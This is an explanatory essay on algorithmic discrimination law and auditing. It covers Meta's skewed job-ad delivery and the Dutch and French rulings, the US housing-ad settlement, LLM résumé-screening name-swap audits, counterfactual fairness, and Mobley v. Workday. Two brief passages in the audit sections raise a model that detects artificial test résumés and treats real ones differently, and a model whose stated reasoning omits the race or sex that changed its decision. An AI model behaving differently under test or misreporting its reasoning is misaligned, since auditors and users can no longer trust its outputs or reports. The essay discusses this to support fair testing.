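The evidence in the Dutch case came from Global Witness, a campaign group that had bought job ads on Facebook in several countries. A lawyer for one of the complainants said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) that the group advertised real vacancies from the job site Indeed, using gender-neutral pictures and wording. The delivery figures came from Facebook's own Ad Manager, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

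Turner, in *Facebook Accused of Sexism With Targeted Job Ads*, reports the results of an early British test, and Ekklesia those of the later tests in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the UK:

| Vacancy | Where | Who saw the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | UK, early test | 96% men |
| Nursery nurse | UK, early test | 95% women |
| Chef | Netherlands | 79% men |
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% women |
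| Mechanic | Six countries | 91% men |
| Preschool teacher | Six countries | 79% women |

These tests were simpler than the paired-ad tests by Imana and colleagues. They did not control for qualifications and covered only a handful of occupations, so they cannot show how much Facebook skews job ads in general. But some ads skewed towards men and others towards women, which rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that one sex uses Facebook more. Meta would also have trouble arguing that women make up 97% of the Dutch people qualified to be receptionists.

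### What Meta admitted and what it failed to show

In opinion 2025-17, dated 18 February 2025, the Institute treated showing vacancies to Facebook users as a service, which brought it under Dutch equal treatment law. It found that Global Witness's research raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, and that Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had not rebutted the presumption. The complainants' lawyers explain this reasoning in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*.

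The opinion records that Meta acknowledged "that the gender data point can be part of the algorithm" and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, 2025). Meta therefore could not make even the simplest claim of non-use, that sex was not an input.

Meta has publicly defended itself mainly by saying that it does not allow advertisers to target job ads by gender in the Netherlands, France and many other countries. That is a good answer to a complaint about advertisers who exclude women, but this complaint was about what Facebook does after the advertiser has chosen an audience. A Facebook spokesperson had also said, in reply to the British complaint, that the system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in" (Global Witness). Relevance is a legitimate aim, and many women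 probably would ignore an ad for a mechanic's job. But a woman who wants the job loses her chance to see the ad because of what the model predicts from other people's clicks. To justify that, Meta would have to show that it cannot show relevant ads without such a skewed audience.

The Institute held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its advertising algorithm produces stereotyping and to take measures to neutralise it. Meta had not shown that it did so. Monitoring by sex would not have required new data, since Facebook already tells advertisers how many men and women saw each ad. Meta could have added up those figures for all Dutch job ads and shown either that Global Witness had picked unusual cases or that Meta's own corrections were working.

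Deleting the gender field would have been a weaker response than a duty to monitor delivery, because each user's clicks and interests could still act as proxies for gender. The monitoring duty applies however the model produces the skew. But it does not set a threshold at which a skewed audience becomes unlawful, and some occupations may attract unequal interest from men and women however carefully Meta neutralises its predictions.

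The finding of indirect discrimination is odd. If Facebook lowers a woman's estimated action rate partly because her profile records that she is a woman, she gets worse access to the vacancy on grounds of sex, which sounds like direct discrimination. The complainants had asked only about indirect discrimination, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Meta lost even though this classification allowed it to offer a justification.

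### The French decision

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after a complaint from Global Witness and two French women's organisations. It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and called this indirect discrimination, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The words "because of their gender" again sound more like direct discrimination.

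The Défenseur recommended that Meta make the delivery of job ads non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report on its measures. In November a Meta spokesperson replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options" (NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*).

The Dutch opinion is not binding either. Dotto reports that a court would have to consider it if the case went further, and that a Dutch lawyer thought it could lead to fines from the data protection regulator. Meta has lost the argument about evidence twice, but so far no one has forced it to change the system.

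### The American settlement: keeping delivery within limits

In the United States Meta did have to change the system, though only for housing ads. Under a 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice, it had to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have recently seen any ad on Meta's platforms. Each group's eligible share is its share of all the ad impressions that this audience received in the past 30 days. The measure, calculated separately for gender and race, is

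variance = ½ × Σ | group's eligible share − group's share of this ad's impressions |

If the eligible audience is half men and half women and 96% of an ad's impressions go to men, the variance is ½ × (0.46 + 0.46) = 0.46. Facebook would have to move 46% of the impressions from men to women to match that audience. For ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement required the variance to be at most 10% by gender in 91.7% of ads and by estimated race in 81%.

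A company can prove compliance with these limits without explaining any predictions, and without the dispute over controls that makes lending regressions hard to interpret, because the baseline is everyone the advertiser made eligible to see the ad. But the proof covers only delivery. If an advertiser targets a mostly white suburb, the eligible audience is mostly white, and an ad that reaches the same mix has a variance of zero.

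Compliance also does not show that the model ignored race or sex, because the correction depends on information about them. The system measures who has seen an ad so far and then raises or lowers the bid for each new user. The part that makes this choice receives the latest variance and a list of numbers summarising the user, but not the user's gender or race. That summary must still carry some information about gender and race, or the system could not tell which bids to raise. A strict ban on proxies would therefore prohibit the correction.

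To measure the variance, Meta also has to know or estimate the traits. It uses the gender users report, but it estimates race from surname and ZIP code. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and Black Americans are four times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain ZIP code. The method multiplies the even odds from the surname by four and estimates an 80% chance that a user with that surname and ZIP code is Black. It will be wrong about many individuals, and if the errors don't cancel out across an ad's audience, the reported variance will be wrong too. Meta also adds noise to its measurements to protect privacy.

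Guidehouse, an outside firm, reviewed Meta's compliance using totals that Meta supplied. It could recalculate the variance but had limited means of verifying the underlying counts.

### Does the correction work?

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical ads. In each pair, one ad was labelled as a housing ad, which turns the correction on, and the other was not. Without the correction, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was less to correct for gender, since the variance without the correction was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases.

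The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they used the average delivery of the corrected ads as the baseline. This choice may make the corrected ads look closer to the target than they were. The result is still informative because ads for golf and for a hair product associated with Black women reached much more similar audiences with the correction on.

With the correction, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. In four of six runs of the hair-product ad, both groups compared saw less of it. An alternative that splits the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group, so the drop in reach seems to come from Meta's design rather than from equal delivery itself.

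The settlement's arithmetic also leaves loopholes. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the ad has equal impressions for both sexes, although it reached 100 times as many men as women. And because every ad above the minimum size counts equally, Meta could meet the race target while leaving the largest 19% of ads uncorrected. Imana and colleagues used a sample of American political ads as a stand-in, and the largest 19% of those accounted for 79% of all impressions. They do not show that Meta exploited this, but one could not tell from the compliance figures if it had.

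Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but without the settlement's targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its impressions went to Black users, compared with 43–44% under the housing label and 60–65% with no correction. This suggests that the correction was much weaker where the settlement's targets did not apply. The result comes from a single ad run on three audiences, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect for job ads generally.

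### Breeze: correcting a disparity before anyone complains

The Dutch dating app Breeze shows each user only a handful of profiles a day, favouring those that its model predicts will lead to a match. Some users had complained of too little ethnic diversity, and Breeze's own check suggested that the app was showing dark-skinned users less often. Breeze asked the Institute for permission to correct this. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) analyses the resulting opinion, 2023-82.

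Breeze explained that people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity and that most of its users are light-skinned. Suppose 90% are light-skinned, and everyone likes 30% of the profiles from their own group and 20% of the others. A light-skinned user's profile then gets a like from 29% of viewers and a dark-skinned user's from 21%, although both groups prefer their own equally strongly. A model that promotes popular profiles widens the gap. As with Facebook's clicks, the pattern comes from users' choices. The law leaves users free to make those choices on a dating app, but the company is responsible for how its model uses them.

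The model had no data on ethnicity and no access to users' photos, so the Institute ruled out direct discrimination. It accepted Breeze's account of the disparity without citing supporting research, and found indirect discrimination. Because Breeze had offered no justification, the Institute said the company was required, not just allowed, to correct the effect. It said a correction would not be positive discrimination, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position rather than a privileged one. This reasoning is nearly the opposite of the American lenders' complaint that such rules push companies into race-conscious choices.

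However, Breeze does not ask its users about their ethnicity. The lack of this data helped it against the charge of direct discrimination, but to find out whether a correction has worked, it would have to start asking users or estimate their ethnicity from their photos and names.

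## Résumé screening by language models: counterfactual name tests

An employer can test whether a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, treats a résumé differently when only the name changes. The employer submits the résumé once under a name that Americans associate with white people and once under a name they associate with Black people. If the model recommends an interview for only one of the two, the name is the likely cause, because nothing else on the page has changed. Nobody could rerun Robin Pocornie's exams this way, changing only the color of her skin.

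Economists developed the method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two of the best-known experiments. In one from 2004, researchers answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. In a later one, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, the gap was 1.6 percentage points. A recruiter would notice two identical résumés, so such experiments mostly show averages over many applications. With a model that keeps no memory between queries, a tester can submit the same résumé under both names and compare the answers for a single candidate.

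### Gaps and flips

Suppose a tester runs n pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. In b pairs the model advances only the candidate with the White-associated name, and in c pairs only the one with the Black-associated name. Two figures summarise the result:

average gap = (b − c) / n

flip rate = (b + c) / n

If the model gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the average gap is the mean difference in score, and a flip is a pair whose scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark.

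Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the gap, but the flip rate counts them all. If a model favours the White name in 50 of 1,000 pairs and the Black name in another 50, the gap is zero, even though one candidate in ten would have had a different result under the other name.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models in this way. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level American jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a candidate should get a phone interview. The table gives five of the results, with flip rates calculated from the published counts. A positive gap favours White names.

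| Model | Only White name advanced | Only Black name advanced | Average gap (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.1 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.0 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.2 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.1 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.7 | 2.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no gap between name groups, but swapping the name changed its answer more often than it did for GPT-3.5-turbo, which clearly favoured White names. GPT-oss-120b advanced only 13% of candidates, and it would have refused nearly half of those under the other name.

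A regulator who compares how many Black and white applicants get interviews would find little wrong with either model. A rejected Black applicant who alleges direct discrimination cares whether the same résumé would have got her an interview under a white-sounding name, and it does not help her that the model treated somebody else worse for being white.

### Race or chance

A flip does not prove that race changed the answer. A language model can give different answers to the same question, even at settings meant to prevent this, and it may react to any change of name, including a change from one White-associated name to another. Gao and colleagues treat the answers as repeatable and report no reruns under the same name, so an unknown share of the flips in the table may be noise. Noise has less effect on the average gap, because random changes affect both names equally and tend to cancel out.

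Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, did run each case twice under the same name. Four models wrote nearly a million short summaries of invented résumés, each of which appeared under eight names (male and female names for four ethnic groups). Three sentences of the summary reported facts and the fourth judged how well the candidate suited the job. Two models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10. With eight names there are 28 possible pairs, so if k of the eight versions reach the pass mark, the flip rate for that résumé is

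k(8 − k) / 28

If six versions pass, for example, 12 of the 28 pairs flip, or 43%.

When GPT-4o-mini scored only the fourth sentence of summaries written by another model, Gemma, no group did significantly better than another. But the flip rate at a pass mark of 6 was 8.8%, compared with 5.6% when it scored the résumés themselves. With Gemma as the judge, the rate rose from 2.9% to 10.2%. Nghiem and colleagues call this "symmetric instability" and warn that an audit of group averages would miss it.

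Much of the instability had little to do with the name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name greatly altered the tone of the fourth sentence, rerunning the model with the same name also altered it greatly. In seven of eight comparisons, name changes across ethnic groups caused large shifts more often than changes within a group. This suggests that ethnicity had some effect, but the names within a group shared a surname, so a change across groups also replaced more of the text.

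The distinction matters in court because a refusal that depends on chance, though arbitrary, is not a refusal on grounds of race. An employer could check a disputed case by running the résumé 20 times under each name. If it passes 10 times under both, chance is the better explanation. If it passes 18 times under one name and twice under the other, that would suggest the name affected the result and would weaken the employer's defense.

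### Which group the models favour

The early audits disagreed about the direction of the bias. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that turn documents into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how closely each matches a job description. They added 120 different names to 554 résumés in nine occupations and compared which names made the top 10%. White names did significantly better in 85% of the tests and Black names in 9%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test.

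Those names differed in frequency as well as race. To mirror the US population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When they used equally rare White names instead, the result reversed: Black names did better in 52% of tests and White names in 22%. The original names are closer to what an employer's real applicants would experience, but the frequency-matched names come closer to isolating race, which is what a claim of direct discrimination is about.

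In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used real applications from 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, changing names, pronouns and titles to cover every combination of four ethnic groups and two sexes. Eight models rated the candidates from 1 to 5. Women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored moderately higher than White ones.

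GPT-3.5 was among the models that favoured women and minorities in the Texas test, but in Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. The two teams gave the model different tasks and may have used different versions of it. An employer therefore cannot assume that the direction of bias found in one audit will hold for its own vacancies.

In Gao and colleagues' audit, every model from 2024 or later (the newest dates from April 2026) either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names. Ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, with Claude 3 Haiku showing the largest gap, 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when training bias out of their models. This is plausible, but the audit does not test it and includes only one model from 2023.

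A model that favours Black candidates also exposes an employer to liability, because after *Ames* a rejected white applicant faces no higher standard than any other applicant.

### Bias that appears in a realistic setting

Employers give a model instructions and a description of the company, which researchers often leave out of their tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied the effect of these additions. They started with a simple test in which four open-source models received a résumé and a warning not to discriminate. The models selected Black and White candidates for interviews at nearly the same rate, with gaps of at most about two percentage points.

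The next test added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With the description from Meta, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description left the gaps about as large.

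Small changes to the instructions had effects that were hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason briefly before answering, but it came back when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either trait.

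A developer's clean test result is therefore weak evidence for an employer that has written its own instructions. The employer would have to repeat the test with its actual prompt, company description and acceptance rate, and again whenever it changes one of them.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the models. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. They averaged these points for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and took the line from one average to the other as the direction for race. They did the same for sex. While the model read a résumé, they moved every point to the middle of each line:

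v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − m) u

Here v is the original point, u is the direction, ⟨v, u⟩ is v's position along u, and m is the midpoint. If the White average lies at 5 along u and the Black average at 3, every résumé moves to 4, and its other coordinates stay the same.

The gaps fell below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

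The edit also worked on a signal it was not built from. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so this gap alone would not prove much about race. But an edit derived from other signals of race reduced the gap, which is good evidence that the models were responding to race.

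The edit also has gaps as a defence in court. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to open-source models. It neutralises one direction per trait, and information about race may survive elsewhere in the model. They also measured success by the difference in interview rates between groups, which can be close to zero even if changing the name still changes individual decisions, some in favour of each group.

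### Signals that a name test misses

If an employer deleted the names from résumés, its model would pass any name-swap test because it would never receive a name. But deleting names can also change the scores. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that some models scored résumés with names lower than the same résumés without names, while others scored them higher.

Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the Texas applications and could still predict race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text. The differences between groups in the models' ratings barely changed. Other details can still be clues to race or sex, since some jobs are much more common among one sex and an interview transcript may preserve the speaker's dialect.

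Changing the name on an application does not change the applicant's dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) links dialect to models' decisions about a person's suitability for work. A tester could check a hiring model for this bias by changing the grammar of an answer while keeping its meaning, for instance from "she has been working there a long time" to "she been working there", which means the same in African American English. A model that marks down the second version would do so under any name, so a name test would show no flips. The employer could reply that the job requires standard English, but it would then have to show that this is true.

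A model may be able to infer an applicant's background without acting on it. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and varied only a short section on interests and community activities, producing 620 versions. They listed English as the only language on every résumé because earlier research had found that listed languages reveal ethnicity. Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, and their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faintest.

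Scores for the minority and Anglo versions of a résumé differed by less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. The shortlists are weaker evidence of equal treatment, because most of the models shortlisted every candidate, so their shortlists could not reveal a disparity.

Chen and Xiao also show that a test's format can produce an alarming figure. When they made the models choose the better of two résumés, with no ties allowed, the models tended to pick whichever came first. The selection ratio relative to Anglo candidates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold that American regulators have traditionally used to flag possible discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the disparity vanished.

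Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious, which is right for a system that is allowed to treat candidates as equals. But an employer with five interview slots and 200 similar applicants has to break ties. If the model breaks them, a preference too slight to show up in the scores can decide who gets an interview.

### What no flips in 3,000 pairs would prove

Suppose an employer avoids these problems, runs 3,000 independent pairs and finds no flips. As with the bank that switched the recorded sex of 3,000 applicants, the true rate p could still be about 0.1%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no flips in n pairs, equal to 5% gives the bound for a test of any size:

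p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

At a rate of 0.1%, a model that screens a million applicants would make 1,000 decisions that depend on the name. To lower the bound to one in a million, the employer would need three million pairs without a flip. A single flip in the original 3,000 pairs would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

Independence is a hard condition to meet. If the 3,000 pairs are variations on 20 original résumés, and all pairs made from the same résumé give the same result, the employer has only 20 independent observations and the bound is 14%. Gao and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale because they used four pairs per job advertisement. They accounted for it by treating each advertisement's pairs as a group when they calculated margins of error.

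The bound also applies only to the average flip rate across the pool of résumés. If only 100 of the 3,000 pairs were for nursing jobs, finding no flips among them would show only that the rate for nurses is probably below 3%. Flips are most likely for candidates near the pass mark, so a sample full of very strong and very weak candidates will make a model look steadier than it is.

The result applies only to what the employer varied, however many pairs were tested. Three million changes of name do not test whether the model responds to dialect or membership of a Black alumni network. The result also does not cover next month's prompt or a new version of the model, and it does not rule out a model that recognises artificial résumés and treats real ones differently. The calculation assumes that the tested pairs are a random sample of the decisions in question, which a statistician cannot check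 from the pairs alone.

### Counterfactual fairness

A name swap changes only the name on a résumé, but a candidate who had grown up as a member of another group might also have gone to a different school or had different jobs. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes these differences into account by defining a prediction as counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group from the start.

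A small causal diagram shows the difference. Each arrow means "affects":

```
group ─────► name ─────────┐
  │                        ▼
  └────────► schooling ──► score
                 ▲
background ──────┘
```

"Background" stands for everything that affects schooling but does not depend on the group, such as effort or luck. The name test changes the name and holds schooling fixed. Counterfactual fairness changes the group, holds background fixed and lets both the name and the schooling change. Formally, for every possible prediction y and every alternative group a′,

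P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the prediction, A the protected trait, X the other facts on record, and U the background. The subscript A←a′ means "if the trait had been a′". Both sides refer to the same person, who actually has trait a and record x.

The calculation takes three steps. Suppose that people in group B get two years less schooling than they would have had in group A, so that

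schooling = 12 + background − 2 (if in group B)

An applicant from group B has 14 years of schooling.

1. Work out the background from the record. Hers must be 4, since 12 + 4 − 2 = 14.
2. Change the group from B to A.
3. Recalculate what follows. She would have had 16 years of schooling.

If the screening model awards 5 points per year of schooling and requires 75 to pass, she fails with 70 but would have passed with 80. The model is counterfactually unfair to her, yet it would pass a name test with any number of pairs because it does not use names.

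The answer depends entirely on the equation for schooling, which data cannot confirm. Suppose that exactly half of each group has a degree. Group membership might make no difference, so that the same people would have a degree in either group. Or it might reverse everyone's outcome, so that each graduate would have no degree in the other group and each non-graduate would have one. Both theories predict the same data, even in an impossible experiment that assigned people to groups at birth by lottery, because nobody lives in both groups. But a tester can run a hiring model on both versions of a résumé and compare the answers.

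Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations are generally unfalsifiable and treat them as provisional conjectures. They still prefer them to a test of averages, which a model could pass while discriminating strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) adds that people who use a causal model must at least state the assumptions behind their idea of fairness. In a lawsuit, however, the employer and the applicant could each state assumptions that suit them.

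Kusner and colleagues tested their definition of fairness by predicting the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that race, sex and a hidden quality called "knowledge" all affect entrance test scores and grades. Under this assumption, a model that used the test scores but left out race and sex was unfair by race. Predictors that used only the estimated knowledge, or only the part of the scores that race and sex did not explain, were fair by construction. Their errors were 5% to 6% larger than those of a model that used all the data.

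Discrimination law does not generally require this much. An employer may count years of schooling, even if past injustice explains who has them, as long as it can justify the practice if someone challenges its unequal effect. A name test is closer to the question in a direct discrimination case and needs fewer assumptions.

### Can sex change on its own?

Both kinds of test assume that one can change sex or race while other things stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this is a mistake about what these categories are.

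Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, even though one could draw a diagram that shows them as effects of being Catholic. If every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the category itself would change, not just one of its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this relation constitutive rather than causal. In their view, much of what researchers call the effects of sex, such as which careers people consider suitable for women, also helps make sex the social category it is.

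Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the gap disappeared within departments. It arose because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. The standard causal analysis tests whether sex still makes a difference when the department is held fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this separates sex from one of the things that give it its social meaning. If people think of mathematics as a male subject, treating applicants differently based on whether they chose it may already be a way of acting on sex.

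They add that sex without its social meaning would be a trait like attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people for their earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but nobody would need a special law against it. Sex discrimination is a distinct wrong because so much in society depends on sex, so a test that removes the social meaning of sex also removes the reason to care about the result.

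Kusner and colleagues had already argued that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many more specific changes that might be impossible to make together. On their reading, an experiment with names changes one aspect of race, which is how others perceive it. This answers the objection that nobody can actually change an applicant's race. It is a weaker answer to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who accept that we can imagine changing a single feature of a single person but deny that the category keeps its meaning when the pattern changes for everybody.

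Despite the objection, a name test can show whether a model's output changes when certain words change, because that result does not depend on what sex or race is. The objection applies to the further claim that a model which ignores those words ignores sex. A model might treat "Emma" and "James" alike and still mark down the captain of a women's chess team. Somebody has to decide whether "women's" is part of the candidate's sex or a separate fact about her, and the model's outputs cannot settle that.

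Courts have sometimes taken a view close to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's. In *Dekker*, the European Court of Justice declined to treat pregnancy as a factor separate from sex. But few items on a résumé are as closely tied to sex as pregnancy is, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann offer no procedure for classifying the rest. They want researchers to diagram what makes up a social category, but an employer could not test its model with such a diagram. They also accept that deciding which ways of acting on the category are wrong would still require a moral theory.

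## Mobley v. Workday and other US lawsuits over scoring software

Rejected applicants cannot run a name test on software they have no access to. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with depression and anxiety, had only his rejections as evidence. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday, a supplier of human resources software, and that all of them turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

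No court has yet decided whether the scoring software discriminates. Judges have ruled on whom applicants may sue, who may join a lawsuit and what evidence the plaintiffs may see.

### A vendor as the employer's agent

The federal employment statutes apply to employers, employment agencies and agents of employers. Workday said it only supplied software. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. She found that he had not given enough facts to show that Workday filled any of these roles, or to identify a specific practice that caused a disparity.

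Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports that the federal agency that enforces these statutes then filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable. In July 2024 Judge Lin rejected the employment agency theory but accepted that Workday could be an agent. According to Mobley, employers used to decide whom to reject and now delegate that decision to the software. The judge contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the employer chose the criterion and the spreadsheet only applied it.

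She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, which left the disparate impact claims. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove that a model used age or race. Workday says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), but proving that would not defeat a disparate impact claim.

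Mobley's own record was enough to start a lawsuit but would prove little at trial. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour, which suggests that no person read the application. But a simple automatic rule, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence, could also reject an applicant that quickly. The number of rejections is also hard to interpret. If a typical applicant has a 5% chance of passing the first screening, and the results are independent, 100 rejections in a row would happen 0.6% of the time. If the chance is 2%, they would happen 13% of the time. Neither figure shows whether the cause was age, race, disability or a weak résumé.

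### More than 15,000 older applicants

In May 2025 Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. This is a collective action, which people must sign up to join, unlike most class actions. She reasoned in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that the applicants all had the same complaint, that Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.

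Workday objected that employers choose whether to turn on the AI features, and that any effect would vary between employers. The judge replied that people whose applications never went through the AI were not in the collective, and that a policy can discriminate overall even if some units show no gap. Workday also denied that it recommends anybody, but its Candidate Skills Match tool compares a résumé with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The judge wrote that a "low" could count as a refusal to recommend, though she left the parties to work out where to draw the line.

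Applicants can join even if they were unqualified for the job, because the alleged injury is losing the chance to compete on equal terms. Their qualifications may matter later, when the court decides who gets damages.

Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period at issue. That figure counts applications rather than people, and includes applications that no AI assessed. In July 2025 the judge added applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday acquired after Mobley sued. More than 15,000 people joined by the deadline, which was 7 March 2026 according to Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

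At this stage the judge asked only whether the allegations of a common policy were plausible, so the certification does not mean she found the age claim convincing. Its only effect was that other applicants could receive notice.

### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Judge Lin disagreed in March 2026, as HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, because an early appeal would not end the case sooner (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). An appeals court could still reverse her, and the age claim would then fail regardless of the evidence about the software.

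On 22 June the judge refused to dismiss the claims under California law. Workday had argued that the state's law did not cover applicants who lived elsewhere and applied for jobs elsewhere, but she found a sufficient connection in the plaintiffs' allegation that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also held that an agent is liable under California law for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs need not first show that an employer broke the law (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

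The same order allowed Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, to proceed with a disability claim. She alleges that hiring algorithms can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery, and screen people out because of them. The judge held only that Hughes was entitled to add this proxy claim to her complaint. Nobody has shown that Workday's tools screen people out this way. The judge struck out a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add them.

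Workday has since answered a further amended complaint and denied liability. On 10 November it asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to bring class actions for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether Workday acted as an agent, whether its tools disadvantage any group and, if they do, whether Workday can justify the disadvantage.

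### What each side would have to prove

For the age claim, the plaintiffs must identify the practice they are challenging and show that it caused a significant disparity. Even if they show, for example, that the tool marks down résumés listing outdated software and that older applicants list it more often, Workday could still win by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Supreme Court put that burden on employers in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008). It is lighter than their burden in race and sex cases, where they must prove business necessity.

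Defendants argue that a disparity proves little until somebody identifies the practice behind it. Workday has a strong version of this argument. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that the three tools at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each employer configures them for itself. "Workday's AI" may therefore refer to several practices with different effects.

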